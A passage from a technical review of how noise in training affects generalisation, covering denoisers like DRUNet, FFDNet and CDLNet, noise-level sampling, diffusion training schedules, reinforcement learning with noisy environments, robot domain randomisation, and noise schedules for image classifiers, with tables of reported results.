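Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Plug-and-Play Image Restoration with Deep Denoiser Prior*, also trained a later denoiser, DRUNet, with and without biases on noise levels from 0 to 50. Within that range, the two versions differed by only 0.01 dB. On an image with noise at σ = 200, the bias-free version scored 23.55 dB and the version with biases scored 18.46 dB, which means its squared error was more than three times as large. However, this was a single image, and the biases started training at random values between −1 and 1. A network with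 the usual small starting values might have done better.

Zhang and colleagues also applied the scaling trick by hand. To test older denoisers at σ = 200, they multiplied the noisy image by 0.25, ran the network at σ = 50, a level it was trained on, and multiplied the result by 4. This requires knowing the noise level, whereas a bias-free network has the scaling built in.

Many newer networks contain parts that break the scaling property even without biases. Layer normalisation divides activations by their own spread, which removes the scale of the input, and the output of GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, does not scale in proportion to its input. *Small, Bias-Free, Blind and Convolutional Denoiser* (Markou, 2026) avoids both in a compact network based on ConvNeXt, a convolutional design. The network satisfied the scaling property with a relative error below 0.0001. A single layer normalisation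 would have raised the error to about 0.9.

Markou trained the network on colour images with noise up to about σ = 64 and tested it on 100 image patches at much higher levels:

| σ_test | Denoised image | Noisy image without clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 65 | 28.9 dB | 11.9 dB |
| 150 | 22.8 dB | 4.6 dB |
| 200 | 20.0 dB | 2.1 dB |

Part of the improvement in the last column comes from clipping the noisy pixels to the valid range, which Markou did before the network received them. At σ = 200, clipping alone raises the noisy image's score to 7.4 dB. The network adds another 12.6 dB, which is still an 18-fold reduction in squared error at three times the strongest training noise.

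Performance fell faster than the rule of 3 dB per doubling predicts, though it didn't collapse. Starting from 28.9 dB at σ = 65, the rule predicts 25.3 dB at 150 and 24.0 dB at 200. Clipping may be part of the reason, because it also reduces the image's contrast, which the scaling argument doesn't account for. At σ = 200, a black pixel averages about 70 after clipping and a white one about 185, so averaging away the noise leaves less than half the original contrast, compared with about 80% at σ = 64.

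Markou did not train a version with biases for comparison, or one matched to the higher noise levels. The results therefore show that a modern bias-free network can work far outside its training range, but not how much removing the biases helps, or how much better a network with matched training would perform.

Real noise may also vary across an image. Zhang and Guo (2025), in *Towards Robust Image Denoising with Scale Equivariance*, compared eight elaborate denoisers with a plain network of convolutions and ReLUs that satisfied the scaling property. On familiar Gaussian noise at σ = 20, the plain network scored 32.85 dB, close to the best score of 32.99. On an unfamiliar mixture of speckle and Poisson noise, it scored 21.67 dB, while the others scored between 16.57 and 21.19. Its small lead over the best of the eight suggests that other design features matter too.

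Their theoretical explanation has a gap. They divide each pixel by its own noise level and assume that the scaling property still applies. But the property holds only when the whole image is divided by a single factor, because each output pixel depends on neighbouring pixels, which may have different noise levels. The argument works approximately where the noise level changes slowly, but the level of speckle noise can change abruptly at the edge of a bright object.

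### Telling the network the noise level

If the noise level is known or can be estimated, the network can receive it as an extra input. FFDNet, another common denoiser, takes a map of the noise level alongside the image. DRUNet does too, and the map improved its scores by less than 0.1 dB at noise levels seen in training. The map may help more at other levels, but only if the network can still use it correctly outside the training range.

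CDLNet builds the relationship into its thresholds. The network represents an image as a sum of small learned patterns, most of which should be absent at any one place. At each step, it sets the weights of weak patterns to zero and shrinks the others by the threshold

τ = τ₀ + τ₁σ,

where training determines τ₀ and τ₁. Noise that is twice as strong produces random pattern weights that are twice as large, so it makes sense for the threshold to grow with σ. If τ₀ were zero, multiplying both the image and σ by α would multiply the output by α, as in a bias-free network that receives the noise level.

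Janjušević and colleagues compared removing the biases with adapting the thresholds, using networks trained on noise levels (σ) from 0 to 55. Within that range, all the denoisers were within 0.2 dB of one another. At σ = 75, DnCNN scored 18.74 dB, FFDNet 23.76, bias-free DnCNN 24.63 and CDLNet, which has adaptive thresholds, 24.80. Removing the biases worked almost as well as adapting the thresholds, and it doesn't require knowing σ.

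They also trained networks only on σ from 20 to 30 and tested them above and below that range. The table gives PSNR in dB on greyscale photographs. I have no separate result for bias-free networks for this range.

| | σ_test = 5 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy image | 34.2 | 28.1 | 20.2 | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| DnCNN | 31.73 | 31.50 | 29.15 | 22.36 | 18.30 |
| FFDNet | 33.23 | 32.43 | 29.03 | 25.27 | 23.73 |
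| CDLNet, fixed thresholds | 31.14 | 31.08 | 29.16 | 22.65 | 17.74 |
| CDLNet, adaptive thresholds | 36.74 | 33.62 | 29.25 | 27.19 | 26.22 |
| CDLNet trained at the test level | 37.95 | 33.89 | 29.26 | 27.22 | 26.35 |

At σ = 5, DnCNN and FFDNet made the images worse, presumably because they removed faint detail along with the noise. FFDNet did so even though it received the correct noise level, so supplying the level is not enough by itself. With adaptive thresholds, CDLNet stayed within 0.13 dB of matched training at σ = 50 but was 1.2 dB behind at σ = 5. The failure at low noise was milder on colour photographs, where DnCNN scored 37.92 dB at σ = 5 and matched training scored 40.48 dB.

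CDLNet received the true noise level in these tests. In practice, a separate method has to estimate it from the image. One estimator reduced CDLNet's performance by at most 0.04 dB but raised the processing time from 13 to 23 milliseconds per image. A faster one added almost no time but reduced performance by 0.57 dB at σ = 5, where a small error in the estimate matters most.

### How to spread the training examples over noise levels

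Training on a wide range of noise levels leaves fewer unfamiliar ones at test time, but one network then has to handle them all. Researchers usually draw the noise level σ uniformly from the range. In *One Size Fits All*, Gnanasambandam and Chan (2020) asked whether another distribution would be better.

The argument for matched training also supports training on each noise level as often as it will occur in use, if those frequencies are known and the aim is the lowest average squared error. But the frequencies may be unknown, and a network with a low average error can still do poorly at some noise levels.

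Gnansambandam and Chan therefore compared the shared denoiser at each level with a separate denoiser trained for that level alone. If R(f | σ) is the shared denoiser's error and R*(σ) is the separate denoiser's, their minimax approach looks for the denoiser f that minimises

the largest value of R(f | σ) − R*(σ) over all σ.

The procedure trains the network for a while, measures the gap at every noise level, gives levels with large gaps a greater share of the training examples, and repeats. A second version minimises the average error while keeping every gap below a chosen limit. The procedure provably finds the best solution if any mixture of two allowed denoisers is also allowed. Neural networks don't generally meet this condition, so for them the evidence is experimental.

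They tested both versions on DnCNN with noise levels from 0 to 100, divided into ten bands, and measured the gaps in decibels. The table shows four of these bands, with each band's share of the training examples in brackets.

| | σ from 0 to 10 | 10 to 20 | 40 to 50 | 90 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate denoisers | 38.04 | 31.73 | 26.66 | 23.84 |
| Even distribution | 37.24 (10%) | 31.41 (10%) | 26.58 (10%) | 23.84 (10%) |
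| Gap limited to 0.4 dB | 37.64 (32.7%) | 31.46 (12.0%) | 26.56 (6.8%) | 23.80 (6.1%) |
| Smallest maximum gap | 37.86 (81.3%) | 31.54 (7.6%) | 26.53 (1.3%) | 23.70 (0.8%) |

With an even distribution, the shared denoiser was 0.8 dB worse than a separate one in the lowest band and no worse in the highest. The training loss helps to explain this, because even the best denoiser's squared error is about 26 times larger in the highest band than in the lowest. Cutting that error by 1% therefore reduces the loss about 26 times as much in the highest band, but raises PSNR by the same amount in both.

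Giving the lowest band 81.3% of the training examples reduced its gap to 0.18 dB. The highest band's share fell from 10% to 0.8%, yet its score dropped by only 0.14 dB, so the network needed few examples to learn to remove strong noise. The new distributions made performance more even across the ten bands but hardly changed the average, which was between 27.56 and 27.58 dB for all three shared denoisers.

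The best distribution also depends on how the gap is measured. When the single-number denoiser is trained with σ spread evenly from 0 to 1, it learns a factor of 0.75. Its squared error is then 0.0625 above the lowest possible at σ = 0 and 0.125 above it at σ = 1. Equalizing these gaps would require more training examples with strong noise. The large share for weak noise in the DnCNN experiment comes partly from measuring gaps in decibels.

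For noise levels from 0 to 50, Gnansambandam and Chan suggest training with about 70% of the examples at levels below 10 and only 2% at levels above 40. This gave fairly even results in three denoisers. They don't recommend this split for every use. A camera that works mainly in the dark needs its best performance at high noise levels, and if the noise level is known in advance, all the examples should have that level.

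### Diffusion models

A diffusion model, a common type of image generator, is a denoiser trained over many noise levels. It starts from pure noise and removes the noise in small steps, so it has to work at every level along the way. Many diffusion models receive the noise level as an input, but *The role of injected noise in diffusion model generalization* (Emmerling, Günther and Kappel, 2026) cites recent work showing that diffusion models can also estimate the level from the noisy image.

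How much a noise level affects training depends on how often it is drawn and how much weight its loss receives. Drawing a level twice as often and halving its weight leaves the average loss unchanged but changes how much the gradient varies between updates. *Variance Reduction for Gradients from Diffusion Teachers* (2026) therefore treats the choice of levels as a sampling problem, and *Variance-Aware Adaptive Weighting for Diffusion Model Training* (2026) adjusts the weights during training to reduce the variation. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (2025) draws each level in proportion to the weighted gap between the current loss and an estimate of the lowest possible loss, an idea close to the one behind the minimax approach.

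Raya, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Noise Scheduling as Information-Guided Allocation in Diffusion Training*, instead concentrate training where a small change in noise most affects how much information the noisy data contain about the clean data. When noise is added without scaling down the data, this rate is proportional to the best denoiser's squared error divided by σ³. The method trains little on very strong noise, despite the large errors there, because slightly more noise hides little that wasn't already hidden. It estimates the rate from the losses during training and adjusts how often each noise level occurs. On standard image datasets, it matched or slightly beat hand-tuned noise distributions. On other kinds of data, including DNA sequences and text, it reached the same quality with as little as a third of the computation.

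## Can training without noise prepare an agent better for a noisy world?

Classifiers and denoisers learn from examples collected by somebody else, whereas a reinforcement learning agent collects its own by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. It gradually learns a policy, a rule for choosing the actions that bring the most reward over time. Noise in training therefore affects both what the agent learns from an experience and which experiences it has.

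The transition function T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. Wind that pushes a drone off course changes this function, whereas a faulty position sensor leaves it unchanged but makes the agent misjudge where the drone is. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, point out that noise on the agent's actions, such as a motor that carries out commands imprecisely, amounts to a different transition function. With observation noise, a single reading no longer identifies the state, so the agent may have to combine several.

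### The indoor-training effect

In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) asked whether an agent that will play in a noisy game should also train in it. The name comes from tennis, where a beginner might learn the strokes faster indoors than in the wind. The researchers wrote simple versions of the Atari games Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout on small grids, so that they could list every state and calculate every transition probability. They varied the layouts, opponents and noise levels to make 60 variants: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. According to the paper's breakdown, 36 of these contain injected noise.

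To inject it, they changed each transition probability p to

(|S|p + δ) / (|S| + Σδ),

where |S| is the number of states, δ is a Gaussian draw for that transition, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The standard deviation of δ was 0.1 for low noise and 0.5 for high noise. Moves that the rules forbid now happen occasionally, so a ghost may suddenly jump across the board. Half of all Gaussian draws are negative, and the paper doesn't explain how it avoids negative probabilities. If they count as zero, about 4% of moves are such jumps at low noise and 17% at high noise.

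The main agents were lookup tables with one entry, Q(s, a), for the long-run value of each action in each state. After each move, Q-learning updates the entry by

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where r is the reward, α is the learning rate, γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The researchers also used SARSA, which replaces the maximum with the value of the action the agent actually takes next. Each agent trained for 1,000 games, and the results are averages over 500 agents.

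On the hardest Pac-Man grid, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained in the noisy game. This happened at both noise levels, with both learning methods and with two ways of choosing exploratory moves. In Pong and Breakout, agents trained without noise did as well as agents trained with it, or better. The effect also appeared without injected noise, when agents trained against randomly moving ghosts and then faced ghosts that could teleport. A similar test in Pong gave a smaller advantage, but the paper's description of the training opponent differs between its text and captions.

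Matched training did better in some settings, including one on the easiest Pac-Man grid. The paper reports learning curves and significance tests, but does not count how many of the 60 variants showed the effect or list the differences in points. The p-values below 0.001 don't show that the differences are large, because with 500 agents in each group, a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation is enough to produce a p-value that low.

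### Exploration and a cleaner signal

Bono and colleagues looked for an explanation in the state-action pairs that the agents tried during training. The two agents had mostly tried the same pairs where noise-free training worked better, and shared fewer pairs where matched training did. In MIT News' *New training approach could help AI agents perform better in uncertain conditions*, Bono compares this to a player who learns only a forehand indoors and then needs a backhand outside.

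The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The paper also reports rank correlations of 0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong between the difference in exploration and the reward gap. But it defines the gap as the noise-free agent's reward minus the matched agent's, so a positive correlation means that noise-free training did better when exploration differed more, which contradicts the explanation. The paper may give the subtraction in the wrong order, since its comparison of groups fits the explanation. Even if so, the correlations are modest and don't show that exploration caused the gap.

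Similar exploration also doesn't explain why training without noise should be better, rather than just as good. A likely reason is that the injected noise contained little worth learning. The researchers drew new noise before each game, so over many games the jumps lead almost anywhere, whatever the agent does. The jumps make distant rewards less certain but seldom change which move is best, so training with them mostly makes the best moves harder to learn.

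For example, suppose one move is worth 1 point and another is worth 0, and noise adds a random amount to each result, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. An agent tries each move ten times and keeps the one with the higher average. If it trains without noise, it always finds the better move, which is also better in the noisy game. If it trains with noise, it finds that move only 67% of the time. This rises to 92% after 100 tries of each move, and after 1,000 the two kinds of training are practically equal.

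Now suppose the better move runs along a cliff, and noise makes the agent fall 10% of the time and lose 20 points. The move averages −1 point in the noisy game, but an agent trained without noise will choose it every time, however long it trains.

So the indoor-training effect doesn't contradict the argument for matching, which assumes unlimited data and a perfect optimiser. Although the learning curves had levelled off by 1,000 games, the noise may not have averaged out. The supplement by Bono and colleagues lists a learning rate of 0.05. If this rate stayed fixed, each table entry depended mostly on recent tries and was never much more precise than a plain average of 39 tries. Longer training wouldn't fix that, though a learning rate that shrinks over time might.

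### From lookup tables to neural networks

The main experiments used lookup tables, which store a separate entry for every state. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, and training with noise can make its function smoother. A table has no slopes between its entries, so the experiments left out this usual benefit of noise. They also provide little evidence about robots, whose sensor readings almost never repeat exactly.

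The supplement includes one neural-network method, DQN, which was tested only on Pac-Man, with 50 agents trained for 10,000 games. Bono and colleagues describe the DQN results as consistent with their other results, but they list deep reinforcement learning as an open question.

An earlier experiment with neural networks found something similar. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) trained and tested agents at several noise levels on the cart-pole task, in which a simulated cart has to keep a pole upright. They added the noise to observations, to actions or as an external force on the pole. Training without noise almost always gave the best performance, even when the test was noisy. Any observation noise in training reduced the score to nearly zero. Training with strong external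 forces helped slightly when the test forces were also strong, but those agents still did far worse than the best ones.

In the experiments with external forces, the researchers extended training from 1 million steps to 1.5 and 2 million, and the agents trained with noise got worse. A shortage of data alone can't explain that, so part of the problem must lie in the training process.

Bordne and Biedenkapp studied that process in three simulated walking and running tasks, using SAC, a common method that trains one network to act and others to estimate the value of its actions. On the two harder tasks, mild observation noise sharply reduced performance. On one of them, running with a four-legged robot, the estimated values grew out of control under strong observation noise, and the networks in most of the failed runs had almost lost the ability to fit new data. Resetting the networks every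 200,000 steps helped, and its relative advantage grew with the observation noise. On the easiest task, noise instead helped the networks stay adaptable. Since Bordne and Biedenkapp scored agents separately at each noise level, their results show how noise disrupts learning, but not whether an agent trained without noise would have done better in the same noisy test.

Training with noise can even improve performance in a test without noise. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that, on a simulated running robot, agents trained with noisy rewards outperformed the agent trained without noise when both were tested without it. The gain was smaller at the higher of the two noise levels.

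### Why robots train in randomised simulators

Evidence from robotics seems to point the other way. Engineers usually train robots in simulation, where falls do no damage, and vary the simulator's settings so that the policy will also work on the real machine, a method called domain randomisation. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, trace it to work from 2017, when a vision system trained only on synthetic images with random textures, lighting and camera positions located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. Later work randomised masses, friction and delays, and OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube using randomisation ranges that widened as the policy improved.

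Policies trained without randomisation can fail badly on real robots. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained with all randomisation and noise switched off. In a simulator that was also free of both, it survived about as often as the other policies, but on the physical robot such policies caused strong vibrations and immediate falls. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) similarly reports low real-world success for robot arms trained on clean simulated data. Its best results came from varying the background, lighting, clutter, table height and camera position together.

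These results concern a different question from the one about Pac-Man. Nobody can train in an exact copy of the real world, so the choice is between one inaccurate simulator and many. A policy trained in only one can come to depend on that simulator's errors. Real vibrations and slips also push the robot into states it never reached in the clean simulator, and Bono and colleagues would expect noise-free training to fail in such states.

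Randomised training can also outperform training at fixed values when the test conditions vary as they did in training, which is the reverse of the indoor-training effect. In *GzDRL* (2026), a simulated drone had to balance a pole while its mass, inertia and motor response each varied by up to 10%. Over 1,000 test episodes with this variation, the policy trained with it earned an average reward of 643, compared with 440 for a policy trained at fixed values.

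Glossop and colleagues found both patterns on the same cart-pole task. Training with noise that changed at every step did harm, but randomising the pole's length and the masses of the pole and cart made the agent much more robust. The table gives the average error, so lower is better. The standard pole length is 0.5, and the three ranges of length were 0.3 to 0.7, 0.1 to 1.0 and 0.1 to 3.0.

| Test | No randomisation | Narrow | Medium | Wide |
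|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cart and pole | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Length and masses × 1.5 | 17.3 | 11.4 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Length and masses × 8 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| Noisy observations and actions | 2.5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Random taps on the pole | 20.6 | 10.0 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The difference is probably because a long pole behaves consistently, so the agent can learn to handle it, while noise that changes at every step is unpredictable. The benefit also depended on the task. When Glossop and colleagues used randomisation to train a simulated drone to follow a circular path, the error stopped falling while it was still high, and the resulting policy had no clear advantage under most disturbances.

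### How much randomisation?

In the table, training on the widest range gives the best results in every altered test but the worst on the standard cart and pole. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes the usual trade-off, in which a policy that has to be safe across very different machines becomes cautious on all of them. It recommends first measuring the robot as accurately as practical, then randomising only what remains uncertain.

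*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) compared three ranges of randomisation for a walking humanoid, training in one simulator and testing at standard settings in another. The error in forward speed was 0.345 m/s with the narrow range, 0.201 with the intermediate one and 0.265 with the wide one. Sideways and turning errors hardly changed. The intermediate range gave the most accurate forward speed even though the test settings didn't vary, presumably because the two simulators differ in ways that aren't covered by the settings.

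The form of the randomisation mattered too. Cha and colleagues also trained policies while small random neural networks disturbed the joint torques in ways that depended on the robot's state. On a soft gym mat, the real robot fell with every policy trained by ordinary randomisation and stayed up with every policy trained with these disturbances, although there were only about three policies of each kind. Cha and colleagues considered it necessary to train half of the simulated robots without the disturbances so that the policies would learn a proper gait.

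For a robot arm placing a banana on a plate, *AffordSim* (2026) varied how far the objects could move in training and kept the range at 10 cm in the real test. Across four models, each tested ten times per training range, the success rate was 5% with no variation in training and 17.5% with the matching 10 cm. It rose to 30% at 20 cm and was 27.5% at 30 cm, a difference of one trial out of 40. Training beyond the test range therefore seemed to help, with no further gain past 20 cm. However, the number of demonstrations also rose from 300 at 10 cm to 1,200 at 20 cm, so the extra data may account for the improvement.

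There is no general rule for choosing the range. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (Hamed, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared five levels of randomisation across 18 simulated tasks and three learning methods. All three methods could benefit, but the effect depended on the task, the method, the training range and how far the test conditions were from the standard ones. He and Xu conclude that engineers still choose ranges largely by experiment.

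Observation noise can do less harm than it did on the cart-pole. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (2026) trained a policy for a simulated robot hand with position errors of 1 cm standard deviation. Its performance stayed above 60% when the errors were three times as large. Adding a constant offset to the random errors did more damage. In a task with a syringe, a large offset made the policy worse than one that ignored the position estimates. The policy received a history of the hand's own joint readings, which may have helped it cope with random errors.

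Some engineers combine clean and randomised training. *HuMBLE* (2026) trained humanoid policies on flat ground first and added rough terrain only after the midpoint of training, so that the terrain wouldn't interfere with learning a natural style of movement.

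## Which noise schedule works best, and does it depend on the architecture?

Adding rough terrain halfway through a robot's training is one example of a noise schedule. For image classifiers, a schedule can add noise to every image or only to some, and the noise can stay constant, rise, fall or alternate with clean training. A network's architecture also affects how much noise it tolerates, even without noise in training.

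### How many training images need noise?

Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 epochs (passes through the training data). They repeated each run ten times. They used Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise and three strengths of blur. They tested each network on clean images and on images that all had the same type and strength of damage as the noisy part of its training set.

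Damaging about 10% of the training images provided most of the benefit, and larger shares added little for any type of damage. With salt-and-pepper noise on 20% of pixels, accuracy on noisy images was about 25% after clean training and about 91% when 10 to 20% of the training images were noisy. Accuracy on clean images fell only from about 93% to 91%. For the strongest blur, the same share raised accuracy on blurred images from about 20% to over 80%. With Gaussian noise, damaging even 5% of the training images helped substantially.

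There is a theoretical reason to expect this. If a share q of the images is noisy, training minimises

(1 − q) × clean loss + q × noisy loss.

Because clean and noisy images hardly overlap, a flexible network can learn the best answers for both. With unlimited data, it would learn the same function for any q between 0 and 1. In practice, q must be large enough to provide varied noisy examples, but even 10% of this training set is 4,500 images per epoch. Gnansambandam and Chan's denoisers also needed few examples of strong noise.

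Accuracy on noisy images was lower at σ = 0.5 than at 0.1 or 0.3, which the paper suggests may be a sign of too much regularisation. But the test images were also noisier at σ = 0.5, which made them harder to classify. Every noisy test used the same noise level as training, so the experiment can't show which level is best, or whether a 10% share is enough when the test noise differs from the training noise.

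### Alternating clean and noisy epochs

In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari made each epoch entirely clean or entirely noisy. The paper gives two descriptions of the cycle, one noisy epoch in every five and one noisy epoch after five clean ones, so the share of noisy epochs was either 20% or about 17%.

A sudden switch to noisy images can produce much larger gradients, especially late in training, when the clean gradients have become small. The researchers therefore multiplied the gradient in noisy epochs by

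0.4 × (average gradient length in the last clean epoch) / (length of the noisy gradient).

This preserves its direction but sets its length to 40% of a typical clean gradient's.

Training with Gaussian noise reduced the clean error of a WideResNet, a convolutional network with wide layers, from 25.7% to 24.9% when it was trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. Salt-and-pepper noise reduced it to 24.8%. Average error on corrupted images fell from 52.6% to 47.5% with Gaussian noise and 49.3% with salt-and-pepper noise. SAM, which trains against worst-case changes to the weights instead of random ones, had errors of 25.0% on clean images and 52.3% on corrupted ones. AugMix had errors of 25.2% and 36.9%.

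They also fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches of 16 × 16 pixels and learns how they relate to one another. The table gives error rates in per cent. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects.

| | ResNet-50, clean | ResNet-50, corrupted | ResNet-50, ImageNet-R | ViT, clean | ViT, corrupted | ViT, ImageNet-R |
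|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 25.8 | 89.1 | 63.2 | 20.1 | 69.5 | 55.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.5 | 88.2 | 62.4 | 19.5 | 66.1 | 53.8 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 25.1 | 87.3 | 61.8 | 20.0 | 67.7 | 54.7 |
| SAM | 24.9 | 88.3 | 62.6 | 17.5 | 63.9 | 50.5 |
| AugMix | 23.8 | 83.2 | 55.3 | 17.8 | 62.4 | 48.6 |
| AugMix + Gaussian | 23.7 | 82.3 | 54.6 | 17.5 | 60.8 | 48.6 |
| AugMix + salt-and-pepper | 23.3 | 82.0 | 54.7 | 17.5 | 61.6 | 48.3 |

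Alternating noise adds almost no computation, and combining it with AugMix usually worked a little better than AugMix alone. But it doesn't replace AugMix, which on its own beat noise alone on corrupted images with all three networks, by more than ten points on CIFAR-100. SAM alone also beat noise alone on every ViT measure.

The ResNet-50 errors on corrupted images look too high. The ordinary network misclassified 82.6% of images even at the mildest severity, while Rusak and colleagues measured an average error of only 60.8% across all five severities for an ordinary ResNet-50. The two evaluations must differ in some important way, perhaps in how the images were prepared, so the gains of one or two points here may not apply to a normally functioning ResNet-50.

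The gains on clean images are also small, and Wiemann and colleagues chose the cycle length partly by performance on clean images, which tends to exaggerate those gains. Their main results and a later table differ by more than a point on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, though the set-up should be the same. This difference is several times the error stated in the later table.

### Does the alternation matter?

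The researchers compared their alternating schedule with constant noise, gradually decreasing noise, a single switch from clean to noisy training, and a single switch from noisy to clean. In this comparison, their schedule alternated ten clean epochs with five that had salt-and-pepper noise on 65% of pixels. It ended with the highest accuracy on both clean and noisy images.

However, clean accuracy dropped sharply each time the noise returned. When training stopped during a noisy phase, the network also beat one trained only on noisy data. The best clean and noisy scores therefore probably come from different stopping points, so a network that has to handle both kinds of image may not achieve both.

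They also varied the number of noisy epochs in a 100-epoch run on CIFAR-100. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Noisy epochs | Gaussian, clean | Gaussian, corrupted | Salt-and-pepper, clean | Salt-and-pepper, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.7 | 52.6 | 25.7 | 52.6 |
| 5 | 25.5 | 50.6 | 25.5 | 51.8 |
| 10 | 24.9 | 47.5 | 25.4 | 51.3 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 46.3 | 24.9 | 50.4 |
| 33 | 26.0 | 43.9 | 25.3 | 49.0 |
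| 50 | 28.3 | 42.3 | 25.3 | 48.8 |
| 100 | 43.4 | 50.7 | 42.0 | 56.0 |

Training with noise in every epoch did badly because the network never saw a clean image. But the usual alternative to alternating clean and noisy epochs is to mix clean and noisy images in every batch, as Rusak and colleagues did, and the paper doesn't test a mixture with the same share of noise. With very small training steps, both methods would minimise the same weighted loss, so any advantage of alternating must come from how far the weights move during a whole noisy epoch.

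Gradient rescaling also complicates the comparison, because alternating improved clean error only when training took smaller steps in the noisy epochs. Without rescaling, alternating raised clean error to 27.6% for Gaussian noise and 26.0% for salt-and-pepper noise, both worse than training without noise. Error on corrupted images fell further, to 43.1% and 47.2%.

This doesn't show whether the alternation was also necessary. Twenty noisy epochs at 40% of the usual gradient length contribute about 9% of the total length, so the obvious comparison would be a constant mixture with about 10% noisy images, close to the share that worked for Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues. Wiemann and colleagues suggest that noisy epochs push the weights out of narrow minima while clean epochs restore fine detail, but a constant mixture might do the same.

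One-way schedules can make sense when the network will be used on noisy data. Jacobson and colleagues got better results on noisy weights by gradually increasing the weight noise. *Ditch the Denoiser* (2025) applies a similar idea to DINOv2, a method that learns image features without labels. The network trains on denoised images first and then on the noisy originals, so it needs no separate denoiser once trained. Wiemann and colleagues warn that a one-way schedule may make the network forget what it learned early on, but *Ditch the Denoiser* gives a toy example in which the network retains what it learned in the clean phase. Ending on noisy data is also less risky when the test data are noisy too.

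### Salt-and-pepper for convolutions, Gaussian for transformers?

On ImageNet, salt-and-pepper noise helped ResNet-50 more than Gaussian noise did, while Gaussian noise helped ViT more. Wiemann and colleagues attribute this to how each network processes images. A convolutional layer combines neighbouring pixels, so the network can learn to rely on small local features, and salt-and-pepper noise destroys individual pixels. A transformer can relate distant patches from the start, which makes it more likely to rely on broad, faint patterns. They argue that Gaussian noise hides these patterns and forces the network to use local detail.

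Maps of the image areas that influenced each network fit this explanation. After noise training, ResNet-50 used a larger part of the object, while the areas that influenced ViT became more concentrated on it. But the maps cover only a few images. The explanation for ViT also seems to conflict with the results of Yin and colleagues, whose convolutional networks relied less on fine detail after Gaussian training.

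The preference is also less consistent than the ImageNet results suggest. The WideResNet is convolutional, yet Gaussian noise reduced its error on corrupted images more than salt-and-pepper noise did, both with ordinary training and when combined with each of the paper's four other methods. On clean images, salt-and-pepper noise did at least as well as Gaussian noise in every case. ResNet-50 and ViT were also trained with different optimisers, so architecture may not explain all of the difference in their results.

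The strength of the two noises could matter too. ViT-B/16 first computes weighted sums of the 768 values in each patch, which makes either kind of noise nearly Gaussian. So after this step, the two should differ mainly in strength and in the loss of contrast that salt-and-pepper noise causes.

Noise settings that suit one network can harm another, even when both are convolutional. In *Impact of Noise on Calibration and Generalisation of Neural Networks*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) tuned several kinds of noise separately, then reused the settings in a different network. On CIFAR-100, Gaussian activation noise reduced ResNet-18's clean error from 37.9% to 34.9%, but the same settings raised a WideResNet's error from 37.4% to 43.2%. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero, lowered both networks' errors, to 31.4% and 32.1%.

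Ferianc and colleagues found that Gaussian input noise made no difference to clean error on CIFAR-100 in either network, which suggests that input noise isn't a reliable way to improve clean accuracy. They considered only σ up to 0.1 and didn't alternate clean and noisy epochs, so their result doesn't rule out the small gains from alternating noise.

### Architecture without noise training

A network can also reduce noise by averaging over many pixels. If a filter averages k × k pixels with independent noise of standard deviation σ, its output noise has standard deviation σ/k. At σ = 0.3, a 16 × 16 average leaves noise of about 0.019, and a 32 × 32 average leaves half that. Similarly, Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) proved in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* that doubling the width of any first-layer filter that mainly passes broad variation reduces the noise variance to about a quarter.

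Larger patches may not always make a network more accurate in noise, because averaging removes fine detail along with the noise, and many learned filters detect edges and textures rather than compute averages.

Kim and colleagues tested 1,174 pretrained vision models on ImageNet, with and without Gaussian noise whose σ varied between 0.2 and 0.44. They ranked the models by accuracy in each test and treated a rise in rank under noise as a sign of robustness. By this measure, transformers with larger patches and lower input resolution did better. But the accuracies themselves show a different pattern for patch size. The table compares three versions of the same base-sized transformer, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k dataset.

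| Patch width | Clean accuracy (%) | Noisy accuracy (%) | Rank, clean | Rank, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.8 | 73.5 | 145 | 118 |
| 16 | 84.5 | 71.2 | 257 | 192 |
| 32 | 80.7 | 65.3 | 719 | 392 |

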